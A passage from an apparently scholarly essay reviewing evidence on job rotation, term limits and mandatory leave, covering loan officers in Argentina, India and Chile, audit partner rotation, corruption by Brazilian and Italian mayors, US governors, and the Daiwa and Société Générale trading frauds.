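Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on the officers' pay, but they knew how many firms the bank later trusted each officer to manage. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year of a relationship went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If the officer kept quiet and the successor downgraded the firm, the damage to the first officer's career was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. Successors who reported bad news within their first six months did not hurt their own careers, since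 they were not blamed for loans they had inherited.

A simplified version of their model shows how these facts fit together. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loans stay sound 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. Officers who report a bad loan admit making it but also show they can spot trouble, and the bank's confidence that they are skilled falls from 50% to 43%. If the bank expects officers to report what they notice, its confidence in one who reports nothing is about 52%, so without rotation an officer does better by staying silent.

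Rotation adds a successor who has an even chance of noticing the trouble and no reason to hide it. If the successor reports it, the bank concludes that the first officer made a bad loan and then missed the signs, and its confidence in that officer drops to 8%. If the successor reports nothing, it rises to 62%. A first officer who stays silent therefore ends up with 35% on average, compared with 43% for confessing. In the bank's records, downgrades were about ten times as common in the third year of a relationship as after the handover, so successors mostly had little left to expose.

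Rotation at the Argentine bank produced most of its benefit before a successor took over, whereas in the last section's example it gave successors a chance to discover a theft after it had happened. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could therefore save part of the cost by rotating only some officers, chosen at random. Random removal made the thief in the earlier example steal sooner, but an officer who is only hiding bad news has nothing to steal.

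Rotation had no visible effect on the oldest quarter of the officers, those over 38. Their ratings did not change as the third anniversary approached, and reporting bad news did them little harm. Hertzberg and colleagues think these officers' reputations were already settled, though they warn that older officers may have differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, rotation, which is meant to limit accumulated trust, had the least effect on the officers who had the most of it.

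The study compares different moments at a bank that rotated its officers throughout, so it cannot show how they would have behaved with no rotation rule or with a move every year. Under the three-year rule, officers still spent much of their second year giving ratings that added no information. They had a reason to wait, since a struggling firm might recover before anyone else looked at its file.

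### Loans that only one person understood

Unlike successors at the Argentine bank, those at the Indian bank studied in *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) mostly could not back up bad news with evidence. The bank lent to small farmers, who kept no accounts, filed no tax returns and had no public credit history. Each of its 14 rural branches in the sample had one loan officer, the branch manager, who met every borrower before approving a loan. The manager had to judge whether a farmer was honest, whether relatives would help in a bad year and whether the money would go into the crop.

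Each loan ran for one year, and the farmer owed nothing until the end. The bank moved its managers after about three years (33 to 39 months in practice), so a manager in the third year could guess which new loans would fall due under a successor. Bhowal and colleagues had records of 43,771 loans made by 44 managers between October 2005 and May 2012. Their main tests used the 29,353 loans from managers who left on schedule.

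Farmers failed to repay 63% of the loans in full by the due date, although many paid later. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term had a default rate 10 percentage points higher than that officer's earlier loans. The difference was 18 points for the last three months and 22 for the last month. Loans that actually passed from one officer to another had a default rate 42 to 48 points higher than other loans, depending on the calculation. This larger gap also includes the effects of the handover and of what the successor did or failed to do.

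Officers probably chose borrowers less carefully when they expected to be gone by the due date. Bhowal and colleagues looked at loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the original officer because the officer's move came late. These loans defaulted about 15 percentage points more often than loans that nobody had expected to pass on. Successors' unfamiliarity with the farmers could not have caused this difference, because the same officer handled each loan throughout.

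For some of these farmers, a successor could easily look up whether they had defaulted on an earlier loan from the same bank. Towards the end of their terms, officers became less likely to lend to past defaulters, even as they grew less careful about information a successor could not look up. This contrast within the same group of officers is better evidence for the role of information than a comparison with Argentina, where the borrowers, the loans and the officers' careers all differed.

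Honest borrowers also suffered from the officers' carelessness. After a farmer repaid a loan that had passed from one officer to another, the new officer took more than a month longer to grant the next one. Bhowal and colleagues think new officers knew that their predecessors had taken little care over their last loans. The new officers' caution is a local version of the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick found in markets where people can easily change their names.

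### How hard information changes the result

Hard information is anything a third party can verify, such as a missed payment or a false figure in an account. Soft information, such as an impression that a farmer is honest, depends on the judgment of the person who holds it. Rotation always splits responsibility for unfinished work between two people. The employer can work out who did what if the record is hard, but the two can blame each other if it is soft.

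Suppose that screening a borrower properly takes a loan officer 12 units of effort, that careless screening raises the chance of default by 20 percentage points, and that a default does 80 units of damage to the responsible officer's career. If the loan falls due during the officer's own term, the expected damage from careless screening is 0.2 × 80 = 16 units, so the officer screens properly. If it falls due after a handover and the bank divides the blame equally between the two officers, the expected damage is only 8 units, so the officer screens carelessly.

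Suppose that a successor can prove from the file that the screening was careless, with probability v, and that the first officer then loses another 20 units whether or not the borrower defaults. Proper screening is worthwhile if 8 + 20v > 12, or v > 20%. Below that level, the first officer does better by leaving problems for the successor, so rotation makes the work worse. The successor may also have too little reason to visit the farmer, since he or she would take only half the blame for a default. Bhowal and colleagues found that loans defaulted more often the longer the incoming officer had handled them, which fits this account but could have other causes.

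The Argentine officers also relied on soft information, including their opinion of a firm's managers. But those firms had financial statements and made payments during the life of the loan, so a successor who suspected trouble could usually find evidence of it. The Indian farmers' loans produced no such evidence until they came due. An employer can make other work more like the Argentine lending by having staff record their evidence and reasons as they go, although these records help only to the extent that someone can check them against facts.

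### What borrowers lose when an officer leaves

Even a diligent successor starts without the predecessor's knowledge. Drexler and Schoar (2011), in *Does Soft Information Matters*, measured how this hurt borrowers at BancoEstado, a bank in Chile. Its micro-credit division lent to businesses with yearly sales below $110,000. Loan officers spent about half of each day visiting clients, checking on late payers and sometimes giving advice. One client, for example, asked during a visit whether it would pay to add a second storey to his building.

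Drexler and Schoar studied loan officers' absences of a month or more, which were due to illness, pregnancy, resignation or dismissal. These causes need separate treatment because a bank may dismiss an officer because the loans are going badly. Illness gives the clearest evidence, since it is unplanned and unrelated to the loans. While an officer was ill, clients were 0.9 percentage points less likely to renew their loan, a fall of about 20%. They were also 2 percentage points more likely to borrow elsewhere and 1.7 points more likely to miss a payment, the latter a rise of 16%.

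Clients with better credit scores lost much less access to loans. A score is hard information that a substitute can read immediately, whereas clients with weak scores depended more on what the absent officer knew about them. Large borrowers with good scores were an exception, because they missed more payments when their officer was away. Drexler and Schoar suspect that some officers had been hiding these firms' troubles, which would fit what Hertzberg and colleagues found in Argentina.

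Pregnancy leave did less damage than sudden illness. Clients took out fewer new loans, perhaps because they were waiting for their officer to return, but they did not miss more payments. The bank and the officer had months to prepare clients for the absence. Scheduled rotation also gives notice, so its effects may be closer to those of pregnancy leave.

Advance notice of a move had the opposite effect in India. Among loans handed from one officer to another, defaults were more common when the first officer had served a full term than when the bank had moved that officer early. An officer who knows the departure date can introduce the successor to clients, but can also stop caring about loans that fall due afterward. Bhowal and colleagues did not know why the bank moved some officers early, so they treat the comparison as only suggestive.

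### Does a fresh look improve an audit?

Company auditors, who check whether a company's financial statements are right, work with far more written records than a rural loan officer does, and other auditors can inspect their work afterwards. The lead partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, may grow friendly with the client's managers or stop questioning methods that the partner approved years ago. A new partner did not approve those methods and can take what regulators call a fresh look.

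In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the limits on how long an audit partner may stay with a client. According to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), lead partners could previously serve for up to seven years and return after two, but now have to leave after five years and stay away for another five. Their firm can keep the client.

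The same researchers obtained confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors. The final study covered about 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication. In the published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audits got worse, on average, over a partner's five years, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

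Undetected audit mistakes, like secret bribes, are hard to count, so the researchers used indirect measures. In a 2017 draft, they checked whether companies later had to correct their accounts, what inspectors found wrong with the audits, and how large the companies' accruals were. Accruals are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment, and managers can use them to flatter profits. The tests could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets for each year of the partner's tenure, so the lack of an effect is probably not due to weak tests. The exception was that companies announced corrections to their accounts more often in the first two years after a change of partner, as they would if new partners were finding old errors.

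Limits on tenure may still be useful. All the partners in the study worked under the five-year rule, and their audits might have deteriorated in a tenth or fifteenth year. A new partner might also notice more but understand less, so that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Audit firms have trouble charging for the time it takes to relearn a client. After a compulsory change of partner, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both then moved back over the following years. In the 2017 draft, the drop in fees was concentrated in cities where audit firms competed strongly, probably because a client with a new partner could more credibly threaten to leave. The lead partner did only a small part of the work, so most of the people who knew the client could stay when the partner left. From 2012 to 2014, the lead partner worked a median of 293 hours per audit, and partners' time made up about 4.5% of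 all hours.

To ease the handover, audit firms also had incoming partners "shadow" outgoing ones, working alongside them before taking over. In the draft, this was clearest at large clients, where the partners' combined hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year and the new lead partner needed little extra time in the first year. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but the newcomer may also absorb the old partner's assumptions before looking at the accounts alone.

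Gipper and colleagues found that audit quality was more likely to change when several members of the team were new to a client. Their draft also found that when companies switched audit firms, the new firm was more likely in its first year to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but inspectors were also more likely to find faults in its audit. Companies in difficulty may be quicker to change auditors, so the switch itself may not have caused either result. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) studied Europe, where the European Union has made it compulsory to change audit firms. It used key audit matters, the issues that auditors identify in their reports as most important, and supported requiring companies to change firms.

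In Italy, two reasonable-looking limits on auditors can combine badly. Companies must change their audit firm after nine years, and the firm must change the partner after seven. If the first partner serves all seven years, the second has only two before the firm must leave. In *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) expected partners with the shorter stay to put less effort into learning the client because they had less time to benefit from it, received too little of their predecessor's unwritten knowledge and faced too little checking by a successor. These partners' audits were of lower quality.

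## Natural experiments with political term limits

A mayor in a last permitted term, like the Italian audit partner with two years left at a client, has little future in the post to protect. Mayors are easier to study because thousands serve under the same rules and public records show how they spend money.

A term limit should reduce corruption by ending the advantages that officials build up in office, such as dealings with contractors, control over staff and a familiar name on the ballot. But it should also increase corruption in the final term, when officials can no longer seek re-election. Because a limit also forces out experienced officials, poor government under a limit could result from lost knowledge as well as from the lack of a re-election incentive.

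Because researchers cannot assign mayors to terms at random, they look for natural experiments, in which a new law, a lottery or a very close election creates groups of officials who are otherwise alike.

### Brazil's randomly chosen audits

Brazilian mayors could not run for a second consecutive term until a constitutional amendment in 1997. In the 2000 elections, some mayors won a second and final term, while newcomers won a first term and could run again in 2004. In 2003 the federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by lottery. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the amendment and the audits to test whether mayors who could run again stole less.

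The federal audit office drew the municipalities alongside the national lottery, with journalists and party representatives watching. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about a week to check accounts, inspect building works and hear complaints from residents. In Itapetinga, in the state of Bahia, they examined $110,000 of federal money for school lunches. Twelve of the 16 tenders had only one bidder. The municipality had announced each tender an hour before the deadline, and the firm that bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

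Ferraz and Finan read the audit reports on 496 municipalities and added up the money involved in rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated invoices. The total was 7.4% of the money audited under final-term mayors. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, which they report as 27% less. The gap widened to 2.7 points once they controlled for differences between the mayors, municipalities, states and audit rounds. An average municipality received about $2 million in federal transfers, so a final-term mayor took roughly $55,000 more than a first-term mayor.

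The municipalities to be audited were chosen by lottery, so auditors could not concentrate on places already under suspicion. But whether a municipality had a final-term mayor was not random. Final-term mayors had won two elections and spent four more years in office than first-term mayors, and either difference might explain why they stole more. Ferraz and Finan therefore repeated the comparison with several narrower groups.

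| First-term mayors compared with final-term mayors | What the comparison guards against | How much less they stole, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the full set of controls | Measured differences | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Those who beat an incumbent in 2000, allowing for how close the result was | Unmeasured differences between municipalities | 2.8 to 4.7 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| Those who went on to win re-election in 2004 | Differences in political skill | 4.0 | 1.3 |
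| Those who had been mayor before | Differences in experience | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Those who had been mayor or local legislator before | Differences in experience | 2.7 | 1.6 |

An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so the close elections alone give only weak support. The comparison based on the 2004 results has a different flaw, because voters had seen some of the audit reports by then and had turned against corrupt mayors, so the winners were probably more honest than average. When Ferraz and Finan instead used mayors who a statistical model predicted would win without the audits, the gap was 3.4 points.

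First-term mayors also had more to gain from bribing an auditor, since a bad report could cost them the next election. If many had bribed auditors, the gap should have been larger for audits in the election year, or for mayors from the party of the president or the state governor. Ferraz and Finan found no such pattern.

### Voters can punish only what they learn about

The audit reports also listed violations that voters would hardly notice, such as holding a tender with too few bidders or spending health money on teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed about as many of these as final-term mayors did, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out that they committed more than about a tenth fewer. If final-term mayors had simply become better at breaking rules, they would probably have broken more rules of both kinds. The prospect of re-election seems to have restrained first-term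 mayors only where voters could see the results.

First-term mayors also worked harder as the election approached. Mayors could apply to the federal government for grants to build roads, schools and clinics. In their first year in office, first-term mayors were 5.8 percentage points less likely than final-term mayors to obtain a grant, presumably because they were still learning how. By the election year, they were 14 percentage points more likely to obtain one.

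In municipalities without a radio station or newspaper, final-term mayors stole almost 10 percentage points more of the audited money than first-term mayors. Where there was one, the gap was only 1.4 points, because final-term mayors stole less and first-term mayors stole more. Ferraz and Finan argue that a corrupt mayor who expects exposure has little chance of re-election and so takes the money in the first term. Voters then remove many of the corrupt mayors, which leaves a more honest group to serve second terms. The gap between terms can therefore be small even where first-term mayors steal a lot.

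### The same test on later audits

Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, extended the test to audits carried out between 2003 and 2015. The 2,197 reports ran to about 185,000 pages, so they used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to find the sums involved in corruption. On average, 77% of mayors had some corruption in their reports, and first-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any. The share of money involved averaged 2.7% and was only 0.15 percentage points lower for first-term mayors. Neither this difference nor the one in the number of cases was statistically significant. Estimates from close elections were near zero.

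GPT-4's figures for the share of money stolen had a correlation of 0.47 with Ferraz and Finan's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People who coded the reports by hand did not agree closely either, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.71. But using GPT-4 to read the reports does not explain the smaller effect. For the audits of 2003 and 2004, GPT-4's data showed an effect in the same direction as the original study. The gap was close to zero for the mayoral terms from 2005 to 2012, both in GPT-4's data and in hand-coded data, and returned for 2013 to 2015.

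Dahis and colleagues think the courts may explain part of this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution and conviction within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. A court can punish a mayor in any term, so the prospect of re-election should matter less when prosecution is likely. Ferraz and Finan had also found only a small gap in municipalities with a resident judge. Still, a pattern across four terms could have many causes. The Workers' Party grew quickly in the 2004 and 2008 elections and may have screened its new candidates less carefully, although the evidence for this was statistically significant in only one of the hand-coded datasets.

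The 27% figure therefore describes one group of mayors at one time. An end-of-term effect that large seems to depend on re-election being the main thing a dishonest official stands to lose.

### What builds up in office

Brazilian mayors leave after eight years at most, so studying them gives little evidence about the effects of longer service. Some Italian mayors stayed longer because a law of March 1993 limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. A mayor first elected just before the law could therefore serve one more term than a mayor first elected just after it.

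Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied 28,058 public works auctions held by Italian municipalities between 2000 and 2005. An engineer set a maximum price for each project, and firms competed by offering a discount. The mayor appointed the official who ran the auction. To separate the effect of time in office from the traits of mayors who stay in office, Coviello and Gagliarducci compared mayors who had narrowly won another term with newcomers who had narrowly beaten an incumbent. They also made a separate comparison around the 1993 law.

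| Effect of one more term in office | Close elections | 1993 law |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | 11.5% lower | 16.7% lower |
| Winning discount | 5.7% lower | 9.9% lower |
| Largest share of a mayor's auctions won by one firm | 25.6% higher | 36.7% higher |

In the close elections, the smaller discount added only about €3,400 (0.6%) to the price of an average €540,000 project, so the change in who won the contracts is more striking than the change in cost.

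Coviello and Gagliarducci have no records of bribes, but they think mayors and contractors need time to find partners willing to collude. For example, if a dishonest mayor had a 20% chance in each term of meeting a contractor willing to collude, the chance of having met one would be 20% after one term, 36% after two and 49% after three. Honest firms that noticed the same competitor winning might stop spending money on bids.

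Each additional term also added about a month to the delay in finishing projects, which is evidence against the explanation that experienced mayors paid more because they had learned which firms did good work. In all but one of the estimates, longer-serving mayors also paid more for ordinary goods and services, which vary less in quality than buildings do. They also left a larger share of auctions to a single official, which suggests one way they could have influenced the results.

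### When the last term is not the end of a career

The 1993 law also made it possible to compare mayors who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. Mayors who could not run again stole more in Brazil, but in Italy they got slightly better results. The Italian mayors' auctions attracted about two more bidders, a tenth of the average number, and local firms won less often.

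These two Italian effects largely cancel out for an ordinary second-term mayor. In Coviello and Gagliarducci's simpler estimates for all auctions, one more term meant 1.9 fewer bidders and being unable to run again meant 2.1 more, so a mayor in a second and final term attracted about as many bidders as a first-term mayor. The damage from long service appears only after separating the two effects, which depends on the only 138 second-term mayors, out of nearly 1,900, who could still run again.

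Italian mayors at their term limit may have behaved well because their careers continued. Voters later returned 46% of them to the same municipal government, for example as councillors, and another 6% won higher office. Promotion was more common in large cities, where mayors at their term limit ran better auctions than other mayors did, while in small towns they ran worse ones.

Mayors in Brazil could also return to office after sitting out one term. In *The Incumbency Curse*, Klašnja and Titiunik (2017) found that 53% of those who won a second consecutive term in 2000 ran for municipal office again in 2008, though only about 14% of the original group won. If the prospect of returning made some mayors more careful in their final term, Ferraz and Finan's comparison understates how much worse mayors would behave with no political future at all.

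### Lost incentive and lost experience

A comparison of first and second terms mixes the official's incentives with the voters' choices. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, set out a model that separates them. Politicians are either competent or incompetent, and voters see whether a term went well but not how hard the politician worked. An incompetent politician always fails. A competent one always succeeds by working hard and sometimes succeeds without trying. The chance of a good term is

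P(competent) × [P(works hard) + P(does not) × γ],

where γ is the chance that a competent politician succeeds without effort.

Suppose that half of all candidates are competent, that competent politicians work hard whenever they can run again, and that γ, their chance of success when they don't work hard, is 60%. This example leaves out the full model's assumption that competent politicians can lose their competence, less often as they gain experience. With a one-term limit nobody works hard, so the chance of a good term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With a two-term limit, competent politicians work hard in their first term, and the chance of a good first term rises to 50%. Voters re-elect only those who succeeded, so everyone in a second term is competent. The limit removes their incentive to work hard, but they still succeed 60% of the time, more often than first-term politicians. If they could run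 for a third term, they would work hard in their second and always succeed.

The example suggests two cleaner comparisons. First-term politicians who can run again have different incentives from those who cannot. Politicians barred from running after one term have the same incentives as those barred after two, but the second group has been re-elected and has more experience. Alt and colleagues made both comparisons using data from 1950 to 2000 on the governors of 14 US states that replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s.

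| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First-term governors who could run again (incentive) | Second-term governors who could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, not clearly different from zero |

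The two effects were about equal in size. This helps explain why earlier researchers had found that governors at their term limit taxed and spent more than other governors in the middle of the century, but that the difference later faded. As states moved to two terms, more of the governors at their limit had already won re-election.

Alt and colleagues treat low spending as a sign of good government because voters tend to punish governors who raise spending quickly. But a state can also spend less by providing fewer services, so the results for growth and borrowing costs are better evidence of competence. They also could not separate the effect of experience from that of selection by voters, since every governor with a second term's experience had won re-election.

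When an Italian mayor reaches the term limit, a deputy can run for the job and, if elected, begin a first term already knowing the work. This makes it possible to study experience among first-term mayors. In *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024) followed 1,203 municipalities from 1998 to 2015. First-term mayors who had served in the previous executive spent less than newcomers, as did second-term mayors. Whether mayors had an election ahead of them made no significant difference to spending.

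A promoted deputy preserves some of the knowledge that a term limit would otherwise remove, much as shadowing does when audit partners change. The deputy may also preserve the contacts with contractors that worried Coviello and Gagliarducci. Promotion is also not random. Boetti and colleagues assume in their model that parties promote only the deputies of competent administrations. If so, part of the apparent benefit of experience is again due to selection.

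The wish for re-election can also lead officials to time their decisions badly in order to please voters. Lisciandra, Bracco and De Benedetto found in *Municipal budget cycle in Italy* that mayors who were running again collected less from property taxes and waste charges in the year before an election, while mayors at their term limit did not. The term-limited mayors resemble Morris's adviser, who could speak plainly once there was no future influence to protect.

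### Parties that outlast their mayors

A political party normally expects to contest elections long after any one mayor has left, so it has a reason to make final-term mayors behave well if it can influence them. Klašnja and Titiunik examined whether Brazilian parties did so, using mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012. They compared municipalities where the governing party had barely won with those where it had barely lost, and looked at the next election.

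Winning an election made the party 15 percentage points less likely to win the next one. The drop was 21 points where a mayor had won re-election and then reached the term limit. Where the party had won with a new candidate, who could usually run again, the drop was about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

Losing a popular candidate when a mayor has to retire should only cancel a party's advantage from holding office, not leave it worse off than a party that had lost. Klašnja and Titiunik argue that mayors govern badly in their final term and voters blame the party, which cannot stop the mayors because they do not need its support. Among the two-term mayors who ran again in 2008, 52% ran for a different party.

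The Workers' Party, which had tighter control over its politicians in this period, did not show the same pattern. Its losses after a mayor reached the limit were no different from its losses when the mayor could run again. This supports the argument, although the evidence comes from only one party.

The evidence that final-term mayors provided less is weaker. In municipalities where a re-elected mayor had reached the limit, the share of spending on health, education and social assistance was about 1.3 percentage points lower than where the incumbent had narrowly lost, and municipal employment grew more slowly. Differences in housing programmes were not statistically significant. Klašnja and Titiunik could not clearly distinguish the effect of reaching the limit from the effect in municipalities where a new candidate had won on any of the five measures.

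### Ways around a limit

Brazilian mayors who sit out a term and Italian mayors who promote a deputy stay within the rules. National leaders have used similar methods with much larger consequences. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms in 2008. He served as prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev was president, then returned to the office in 2012.

A president may also have enough power to change the limit. El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, but in 2021 the constitutional court allowed Nayib Bukele to run again. The judges had taken their seats a few months earlier, after a legislature controlled by his party dismissed their predecessors. Bukele won a second term in 2024. On 31 July 2025 the legislature amended the constitution to allow presidents to run any number of times.

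Leaders who expect to escape a limit don't expect any term to be their last, so they may not show the end-of-term effect. But voters also lose the change of leader that the limit was meant to bring. Leaders escape limits with the help of allies and appointments, which are among the advantages a term limit is meant to end, so a limit may fail just when a leader has accumulated the most power. Mayors in Brazil and Italy could not rewrite the national rules that bound them, which makes them easier to study but a poor guide to how well limits restrain presidents.

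### Comparing limits with no limits

Someone deciding whether to adopt a term limit would want to know how officials behave with and without one, but Ferraz and Finan compared mayors' first and final terms under the same two-term limit. They say their data cannot show how mayors would act if they could run a third time or indefinitely, and that higher corruption in final terms does not by itself justify abolishing limits. Without limits, incumbents might become entrenched and discourage better candidates from entering politics.

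Alt and colleagues compared US states that had a two-term limit with states that had none. Taxes were about 3% higher under second-term governors at their limit than under those who could run again, a difference of borderline statistical significance. States with governors at their limit also paid about 0.12 points more in interest. Differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

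Even this comparison misses part of what a limit might change. No state in it adopted or dropped a limit during the period studied, and the calculation removes lasting differences between states, so it compares only how governors in each group changed between their first and second terms. If a limit made every term in a state somewhat better or worse, for example by attracting different candidates, the calculation would remove that effect along with the state's other fixed features.

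Coviello and Gagliarducci's data include 435 mayors in a third or fourth term, which a two-term limit would normally rule out. But by the time of the auctions, the 1993 law barred about 82% of the third-term mayors and 88% of the fourth-term mayors from running again, so even the longest-serving officials in these studies were mostly in a final term.

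## Mandatory leave: supervisory rules, fraud cases and case surveys

A bank can have someone else examine a trader's books every year by requiring the trader to take two weeks of leave, whereas a town may wait eight years for a new mayor to examine its books. Because the trader returns to the same post, mandatory leave doesn't create a last day on which betrayal becomes worthwhile, and the bank goes without the trader's knowledge only briefly. Whether the bank learns anything depends on what happens at the trader's desk during the leave.

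### Why some frauds need regular upkeep

Suppose a clerk who records customers' payments pockets $1,000 that Adams sent on Monday. Adams will complain if the next statement shows the bill as unpaid, so when $1,000 arrives from Baker on Tuesday, the clerk credits it to Adams. Baker's account is now short, and the clerk needs Wednesday's payment from Clark to cover the shortage. Accountants call this lapping. The clerk stole only once but has to make a new false entry whenever the shortage is about to appear on a customer's statement.

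If the clerk stays home on Wednesday, a colleague opens the mail and credits Clark's payment to Clark. Baker's account stays short, so Baker gets a reminder for a bill already paid and calls about it. The colleague also answers that call and has no reason to cover up the problem.

The clerk had been both altering records and answering questions. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, gives both as reasons why a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler's constant presence. The FDIC insures deposits at US banks and supervises many of them. Its *Insider Fraud and Abuse* (2021) describes a version that involves only the bank's own ledger. An employee hides a shortage in an account for unsettled items and replaces the entry every other day so that it never looks old enough to investigate.

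A two-week absence would interrupt about seven of those replacements. A scheme that needs attention less often is harder to catch. If a false entry has to be renewed every 30 days, a two-week absence starting on a random date has about a 47% chance of including a renewal date. But a thief who knows the dates in advance can renew the entry just before leaving and cut that chance to zero.

Some frauds need no upkeep. In the 2026 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 39% of cases involved forged physical documents. A forged invoice that has passed through the accounts can sit in a file for years, and a substitute who does only the current day's work will not open that file.

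### What US supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* in 1996 with a covering letter, SR 96-37. It wrote that recent illegal trading with large losses had made a reminder necessary, but named no bank. Its October 2025 revision of the guidance only removed references to reputational risk.

The Federal Reserve wants each bank to begin by identifying its sensitive posts, mainly those held by people who can carry out transactions, sign for the bank or access its books. Traders and wire-transfer staff who also reconcile accounts deserve particular attention. Employees in sensitive posts should be away for at least two consecutive weeks, and long enough for all their pending transactions to clear. Otherwise, a false trade due to settle in the third week could still be pending when the employee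 returns.

The bank also has to cut off the absent employee's remote access, and colleagues should not carry out the employee's instructions. Otherwise the employee could keep a fraud going from a laptop or by phoning an assistant. Above all, someone else has to process the absent employee's daily work. The FDIC manual warns that if nobody does, the policy may lose most or all of its benefit.

Banks may rotate staff through different assignments instead of requiring leave, or do both. The Federal Reserve suggests that small banks might rotate people continuously, since two weeks without a key employee could be a heavy burden. Managers may also grant waivers if they document them and tell the internal auditors. Waivers are a weak point because the most trusted and least replaceable employees have the best case for one.

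Both agencies' texts on leave are guidance, not law or regulation. The Federal Reserve says what banks "should" do. The FDIC manual recommends the two-week absence. If a bank falls short, examiners are to encourage it to adopt other controls and have its directors approve the exceptions every year. Examiners who still find the policy deficient raise it with the chief executive. The 2021 FDIC document lists an annual two-week absence among points for examiners to consider, but they need not cover every point at every bank.

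Some related duties are binding. An FDIC regulation requires banks to have an internal audit programme that adequately monitors their controls, and a Federal Reserve regulation requires foreign banks to report suspected crimes within 30 days. Supervisors can also impose specific duties on a single bank by order, as they did after a long-running fraud collapsed at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa.

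### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds for the Daiwa branch. The Federal Reserve's (1995) charges against Daiwa relied on a written confession he had sent to the bank's president, in which he admitted losing about $1.1 billion in unauthorised trading between 1984 and mid-1995. He also ran the department that held securities in safekeeping for the branch and its customers, so he could sell those securities to cover his losses. His influence over the record-keeping staff also allowed him to falsify the records.

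Examiners criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and November 1993. Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe he no longer controlled both trading and safekeeping. The Federal Reserve had reason to think nothing had changed. Daiwa knew about the losses by July 1995 but did not tell the US authorities until September.

The evidence about Iguchi's holidays comes from the press. Neither the charges nor the order that the Federal Reserve and New York State issued with them mentions leave. The order required daily reports on trading and an independent monitor for the safekeeping business. The Independent reported that Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days off at a time. His superiors saw this as dedication, and Daiwa officials only later suspected that he had feared discovery. Time's *A Blown Billion* also described short, rare vacations, and gave the prosecutors'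 count of 30,000 unauthorised transactions, which works out to about 11 per working day over 11 years.

Daiwa's shareholders later sued its directors in Osaka and argued, among other things, that the bank should have made holidays compulsory. The district court rejected that argument and held that the lack of a holiday rule was unrelated to the directors' negligence. Yamada summarizes the judgment in English in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*.

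The court blamed a different omission, the failure to confirm the branch's balance of US Treasury securities directly with Bankers Trust, the bank that held them. The inspectors checked the balance through Daiwa's own safekeeping department, which Iguchi ran, so he could forge the statement they relied on. The court considered no other check, alone or in combination, sufficient without direct confirmation. It ordered the directors to pay about $775 million in all, part of it for hiding the affair from the US authorities.

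The court and the Federal Reserve disagreed about separation of duties. The Federal Reserve blamed the branch for letting one man control trading and safekeeping. The court noted that the branch already had rules separating dealers from record-keepers when the illegal trades began. The court could not conclude that the branch's system was inadequate because it did not clearly understand Iguchi's methods.

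Two weeks away might have ended Iguchi's fraud if his substitute had asked Bankers Trust for a balance, which would have revealed the missing securities at once. A substitute who trusted the department's own statements might have noticed nothing. Iguchi's short holidays fit the idea that his scheme needed upkeep, but his confession exposed him, so nobody knows what a longer absence would have revealed.

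### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Managers at the French bank Société Générale had noticed that the trader Jérôme Kerviel avoided holidays. *Mission Green* (2008), by the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he made secret bets on share prices from 2005. By 18 January 2008 he had bought €49 billion of share-index futures, although the risk limit for his whole desk was €125 million. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the position, or €4.9 billion after counting his hidden profits from 2007.

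Hiding the bets took constant work. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that he had entered to make his real positions look balanced. He often gave them a start date far in the future, because the bank did not confirm such trades until a few days before that date. He would cancel each one before the bank confirmed it and enter another in its place.

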